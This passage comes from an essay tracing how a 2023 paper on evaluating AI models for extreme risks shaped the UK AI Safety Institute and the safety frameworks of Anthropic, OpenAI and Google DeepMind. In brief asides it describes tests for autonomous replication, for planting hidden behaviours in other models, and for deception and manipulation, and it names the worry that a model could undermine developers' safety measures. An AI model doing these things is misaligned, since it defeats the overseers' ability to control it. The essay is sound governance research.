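The statement goes further than the White House commitments by giving governments a part in the testing, but it falls well short of the paper in other respects. It covers testing before and after deployment but not during training, and harmful capabilities but not alignment. It also doesn't follow the paper on compulsory audits or on keeping dangerous models from release, since it gives governments no right to examine a model and places no duty on companies to withhold one that does badly in testing. It cites no paper, as one would expect of a text that heads of government had to agree on.

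In the same statement Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, a public body to test advanced models and research their safety. The United States announced its own institute that month. The British institute's first task was to have an evaluation process ready for the next generation of models, some of which companies would release in 2024. It continued the taskforce's work with many of the same partners. techUK's *First Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* lists the institute's priorities as evaluating advanced models, doing foundational safety research and exchanging information. By spring 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers and was arranging secondments with its counterparts abroad (AI Safety Institute, 2024).

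### The co-authors in government

At least six of the paper's 21 authors had named roles in the British work: Avin, Ho, Yoshua Bengio, Paul Christiano, Divya Siddarth and Jade Leung.

Bengio and Christiano joined the taskforce's advisory board and reviewed the discussion paper. The discussion paper cites the May paper, which either of them could have recommended as an adviser or a reviewer. So could a third reviewer, William Isaac, who is thanked in the May paper for his comments. But the reviewers only offered comments, and the discussion paper expressly doesn't represent their views. Bengio later chaired the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, an independent review of the evidence whose full version appeared in January 2025.

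Siddarth came on secondment from the Collective Intelligence Project, with its co-founder Saffron Huang, to develop social evaluations of frontier models. That work was not closely related to the paper's subject, so the secondment is weak evidence that the government was adopting the paper's proposals.

Leung, who had co-organised the February workshop and co-written both the May and the July papers, is the most important link between the May paper and the institute. Leung joined the British team in October 2023 and by the following spring was the institute's chief technology officer, helping to run its testing programme. This was too late to explain the taskforce's turn to evaluation, which was complete by early September, but in time to affect how the institute tested models. Leung also brought experience from OpenAI and the workshop, and the appointment alone gives no way to separate their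 influence from the paper's.

Shevlane was not on the advisory board or the review panel, and is not among the experts thanked in the annex. Any influence Shevlane had on these bodies probably came through the paper or through co-authors.

Given this overlap of people, one could object that a small circle with close ties to the AI companies chose which risks the government would worry about and how it would measure them. The objection has some merit. The Alignment Research Center, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, all thanked in *Emerging processes*, each employed at least one co-author of the May paper. The government also showed the guide to the companies before publishing it, and the taskforce needed their cooperation to test anything.

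But the government also thanked the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Alan Turing Institute, the British Computer Society and four academics from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. Some of the content suggests that a wider range of concerns influenced the drafters. The guide recommends testing for bias and discrimination, which the May paper leaves to existing evaluations. The officials behind the annex were also wary of the companies, and warned that commercial incentives were "highly likely to influence the public and private statements from industry figures". However, the list of contributors doesn't show whose suggestions the drafters accepted, and the bias tests might equally have come from the White House commitments.

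### How the British evidence grades

Officials cited the paper in the summit's discussion paper to support a warning about the limits of testing. This documented influence is firmer than anything in the American record, but it is limited to a single sentence in a background document that did not set policy.

The evidence that Shevlane's paper influenced *Emerging processes* is circumstantial, but fairly strong for the sequence of tests before, during and after training. The wording on propensities, the staged tests and the contributions from co-authors' organisations all suggest the paper's influence. The term "controllability" and the citation of *Frontier AI Regulation* suggest that some of this influence was indirect, and ARC's own experience explains the passages on replication and outside access at least as well as the paper does.

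The taskforce was created before the paper, so its creation is a parallel development. Its later turn to evaluation has only a weak, circumstantial link to the paper, because it worked directly with the people who had already run such tests. The UK institute's link to the paper is also circumstantial, but stronger from October 2023 onwards because of Leung's position.

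## The AI companies' frontier safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on which capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. In their paper, Shevlane and his co-authors asked developers to write such policies, and Fortune's *Top A.I. companies are getting serious about A.I. safety* (2023) suggested that the paper's ideas "could wind up forming the basis for an industry-wide effort". Within a year, three companies that employed co-authors of the paper had published frameworks: Anthropic in September 2023, OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

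All three frameworks rest on capability thresholds. The paper fixes none, so the companies must have got their main mechanism from somewhere else.

### ARC Evals and responsible scaling

The companies got the idea for these frameworks largely from the evaluations team ARC Evals, later renamed METR. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, published on 26 September 2023, the team proposed that each developer state in advance how capable a model it could handle safely with its existing protections. If a model exceeded that limit, the developer would stop deploying it, or stop building more capable ones, until its protections were adequate. A good policy would specify the limits, the protections, the tests, the response to a bad result, and some way for outsiders to check that the company was keeping its commitments.

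ARC Evals gave the example of a model that could walk a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work needed to make a biological weapon. If the developer can't reliably stop users from getting that help, it should not deploy the model, even internally. If it can't protect the weights from theft, it should secure them as well as possible and avoid developing further models with the same ability until its security improves. Shevlane and colleagues would have the developer assess the risk and decide what to do after seeing the evaluation results, whereas ARC Evals would have it make much of that decision beforehand, when it has less incentive to justify a release.

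METR credits Paul Christiano with "much of the intellectual content and design" of these policies. Christiano also co-wrote Shevlane's paper, so he was largely responsible for the element it lacks. He may have developed the idea while working on the paper, or independently of it. The ARC Evals proposal does not cite the paper, and a shared author is no reason to credit the paper with an idea it doesn't contain.

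Anthropic (2023) wrote that it had designed its commitments in the spirit of the framework that Christiano and ARC Evals were developing, although its policy took effect a week before ARC Evals published its proposal. When it announced the policy, Anthropic also credited ARC Evals with "originating and spearheading" the framework.

### Three versions of one mechanism

The table compares the first version of each framework. Effective compute measures the computing power used to train a model, adjusted to include improvements in algorithms.

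| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities tested | Help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber attacks; autonomous replication | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; autonomy | Autonomy; biosecurity; cybersecurity; machine learning research |
| Thresholds | AI Safety Levels, with the third defined as the next danger point | Low, medium, high or critical risk in each category | Seven Critical Capability Levels across the four areas |
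| Required response | Pause training until the next level's security measures are ready; delay deployment until its safeguards are | After safeguards, deploy only at medium or below and develop further only at high or below | Write a response plan; if safeguards aren't ready, halt work or add protocols such as more precise tests |
| Frequency of tests | Every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months | As often as needed, including whenever effective compute more than doubles | Aim of every sixfold increase in effective compute, and every three months of fine-tuning |
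| Role of outsiders | Advice on tests and expert red-teaming; audits suggested only for level 4 | Independent audits, at intervals set by an internal advisory group or on request from leaders or the board | Still under consideration |
| Credits | Christiano, ARC Evals, and government proposals in the UK, EU and US | ARC Evals' proposal | Shevlane's 2023 post, METR, the UK government, Anthropic and OpenAI |

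Anthropic modelled its levels loosely on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. It put Claude 2 at level 2, which covers models that show early signs of dangerous abilities. A model reaches level 3 if it substantially increases the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with search engines and textbooks, or shows early signs of being able to replicate by itself.

To test for replication, Anthropic drafted five sample tasks, such as exploiting a flaw in a website's database and planting a hidden behaviour in another language model. Each was meant to take a human expert two to eight hours. A model passes a task if it succeeds once in ten attempts, and it crosses the warning line if it passes at least half the tasks.

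The warning line is deliberately lower than the danger point. Suppose a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute. Anthropic wanted its tests to give a warning at a sixth of that, 100 units. If a model just under 100 units passes as safe, the next test comes after a fourfold increase, at just under 400, which is well short of 600. Google DeepMind also planned for warnings at least a sixfold increase in effective compute before the danger point, but it aimed to test only once every sixfold increase. Its next test in this example could come just under 600, which leaves almost no time to react unless the warnings come earlier than planned.

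OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) has the most detailed scale. In cybersecurity, a model reaches medium risk if it makes attackers much more productive, for instance by more than halving the time they need for key tasks. It reaches critical risk if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in any software without human help. OpenAI called its thresholds speculative and expected to revise them. Its chief executive, or someone the chief executive named, would decide how to respond to the results, and the board could overrule that decision.

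OpenAI's categories also cover the most of the paper's nine capabilities. They cover six, counting deception, which OpenAI tests for as part of persuasion, and AI research, which it tests for as part of autonomy. Google DeepMind covers four and Anthropic three, though Anthropic expected autonomous AI research to be one sign of level 4. But OpenAI may not have taken its categories from the paper. When it announced the team behind the framework in *Frontier risk and preparedness*, it listed the fourth category as "autonomous replication and adaptation", which is ARC Evals' phrase.

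### What the frameworks share with the paper

All three companies assess a model's abilities before taking its safeguards into account. OpenAI tests versions without safeguards, including some that it fine-tunes for a particular misuse. Anthropic disregards safety training when it assigns a level, because someone who stole the model could almost certainly remove that training for less than 1% of the model's training cost. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines each threshold as a point at which a model may pose heightened risk without safeguards.

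This has much the same effect as the paper's rule of thumb, which assumes that someone misuses the model or that it is misaligned. However, none of the companies repeats the rule. Anthropic's concern about theft is also central to ARC Evals' proposal, so the common approach is weak evidence that the paper influenced any of the companies.

The documents overlap slightly in how they measure harm. Shevlane and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI all treat hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as catastrophic. The paper's figure for deaths is tens of thousands and Anthropic's is thousands, while OpenAI refers only to many people being killed or severely harmed. Neither company credits the paper for the dollar figure, and each could easily have arrived at such a round sum independently.

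The frameworks took up little of the paper's other main proposal, alignment evaluation. OpenAI came closest, because its protections against critical risk included dependable evidence that a model would not start critically dangerous tasks unless explicitly told to. Anthropic put off the problem to level 4, where it thought developers might have to make an "affirmative case" that a model would not undermine their safety measures. Google DeepMind listed misaligned AI as a possible addition to later versions. Thresholds for abilities were easier to write because nobody had a reliable test of a model's inclinations.

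### The trail of citations at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's documents credit the paper more clearly than those of any other company. The earliest evidence is in its reply to the British government, which requested companies' policies before the Bletchley summit and published those of seven, including all three discussed here. Google DeepMind (2023) wrote that developers' tests should include "evaluation for extreme risks, as we laid out in a recent publication". The publication is almost certainly Shevlane's paper, whose title contains the phrase "evaluation for extreme risks".

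The reply also borrows from Shevlane's post about the paper. Both texts give the same warnings in the same order: future systems could plausibly carry out cyberattacks, deceive people in dialogue, manipulate them into harmful acts, develop weapons, operate other high-risk AI systems, or help people do any of these things. Both then add that alignment failures could cause unintended harm. Google DeepMind attributes the list only to "researchers".

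By contrast, the *Responsible Capability Scaling* section of Anthropic's reply restates the commitment to pause and does not mention the paper.

Even in October 2023, Google DeepMind mixed the paper's ideas with others. It was designing tests for biosecurity, cybersecurity, persuasion and manipulation, and "autonomous replication and adaptation", which is ARC Evals' phrase rather than the paper's "self-proliferation". It was also considering risk categories with precautions attached. The company would place a model in a category before training, based on similar earlier models, and check during training that the new model was not performing much better than predicted. After training, an expert committee could relax the precautions if the test results justified it. These stages resemble the paper's, but the paper has no such categories.

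Shevlane and colleagues had described early work on manipulation led by co-author Mary Phuong, including a game in which a model tries to get an unwitting person to say a chosen word. In March 2024 Phuong and colleagues published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, which described a broader set of tests. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) reports that the team tried these tests on the company's most advanced models, with an emphasis on autonomous agents. It says the team also studied how to measure how close a model is to succeeding at a task it still fails, and asked expert forecasters to predict future capabilities. These methods could help developers make the forecasts recommended in the 2023 paper.

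Dragan and colleagues state that the framework "builds on our research on evaluating critical capabilities in frontier models", linking to both Shevlane's 2023 post and the March 2024 paper. The framework document links to the 2023 post, which shares its "early warning" language, but not to the paper. Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* also connected the framework to this research, reporting that it incorporated more than a year of work on early warning systems.

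Google DeepMind also names eight of the paper's ten DeepMind authors in its acknowledgements for the framework. Lewis Ho and Sebastian Farquhar were among the framework's developers, Allan Dafoe was one of its leaders, and Shevlane, Phuong, Iason Gabriel, Will Hawkins and Vijay Bolina contributed. This overlap makes it hard to say how much the paper contributed, because the same people could have written a similar framework without publishing the paper first. A company also has an obvious reason to cite its own research. Still, the links show that Google DeepMind regarded the framework as a continuation of the paper's work.

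The company gives other sources for the thresholds. It says the wider discussion of responsible capability scaling informed the framework, and cites the British guide, ARC Evals' proposal, Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's framework. It also thanks METR for its expertise on the subject. One threshold is the ability to significantly accelerate AI research at a leading laboratory, such as by tripling the pace of algorithmic improvement.

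The framework also leaves out some of what the paper proposed. It has no threshold for persuasion, although the company had called that area a priority seven months earlier. It also does not commit the company to outside audits. The company said only that it would explore how to involve independent third parties and when to alert the relevant authorities.

### From Seoul to state law

Later in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, OpenAI and other companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which spread such frameworks to more developers. The first three frameworks were already public by then, and any influence of the paper on the commitments probably came through those frameworks. OpenAI wrote that the commitments asked companies to share information about how they reduce risks, and that this matched steps it had already taken. In a progress report for the next summit, in Paris, OpenAI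 (2025) cited its rule against further developing models that remain above high risk after safeguards.

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training whenever a model's abilities were about to exceed what the company's security could handle, and to arrange its finances so that it could afford to pause. Version 3.0 of its policy, dated 24 February 2026, dropped the unilateral commitment to pause, which had been the strictest part of the policy. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the new version as a response to practical problems that emerged over more than two years of use.

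ARC Evals had foreseen that such promises might lead cautious developers to stop while reckless ones carried on. It suggested that a company could keep going in that situation if it had exhausted the alternatives, pressed hard for regulation, and openly admitted that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic's original policy also allowed for substantial loosening in an extreme emergency. Shevlane and colleagues also recommended pausing, but did not work out what a company should do if its competitors refused.

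External audits have advanced more through law than through company policy. Anthropic supported them early, calling for technically skilled third-party auditors and mandatory external red-teaming in a June 2023 comment to a US government agency (Anthropic, 2023). But where testing is voluntary, a company can still refuse it. In September 2026, ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported that Anthropic had apparently refused to let Britain's institute, now called the AI Security Institute, test a model before release. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before.

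California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026, and New York will do so from January 2027. Illinois went further in July 2026 with the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. This requirement is close to what the paper recommended to policymakers in 2023, but the similarity doesn't show that legislators got the idea from the paper. The requirement to publish frameworks has a closer precedent in the companies' own practice. In its response to a draft report by the California governor's AI working group, Anthropic argued that many of the report's recommendations already reflected industry practice, and gave its own scaling policy as an example.

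### A grade for each company

The paper had a documented influence on the approach to testing and early warning in Google DeepMind's framework. The company cited the paper in its October 2023 reply, and both the framework and its announcement link to Shevlane's post about the paper. The framework's thresholds and the precautions tied to them developed in parallel, and the company traces them to the work on responsible scaling.

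Anthropic's policy developed mainly in parallel with the paper, since the company names ARC Evals as the source of the policy's central idea. Jack Clark, who worked at Anthropic, and Christiano, whom the policy credits, helped write the paper. Their involvement is only circumstantial evidence of a link between the paper and the policy's general approach to testing.

OpenAI's framework gets the same grade for its thresholds, because OpenAI acknowledges ARC Evals' proposal but not the paper. The framework's broad list of capabilities and its demand for evidence of alignment have a weak circumstantial link to the paper. Jade Leung and Daniel Kokotajlo were at OpenAI when they co-wrote the paper, but Leung joined the British government two months before the framework came out.
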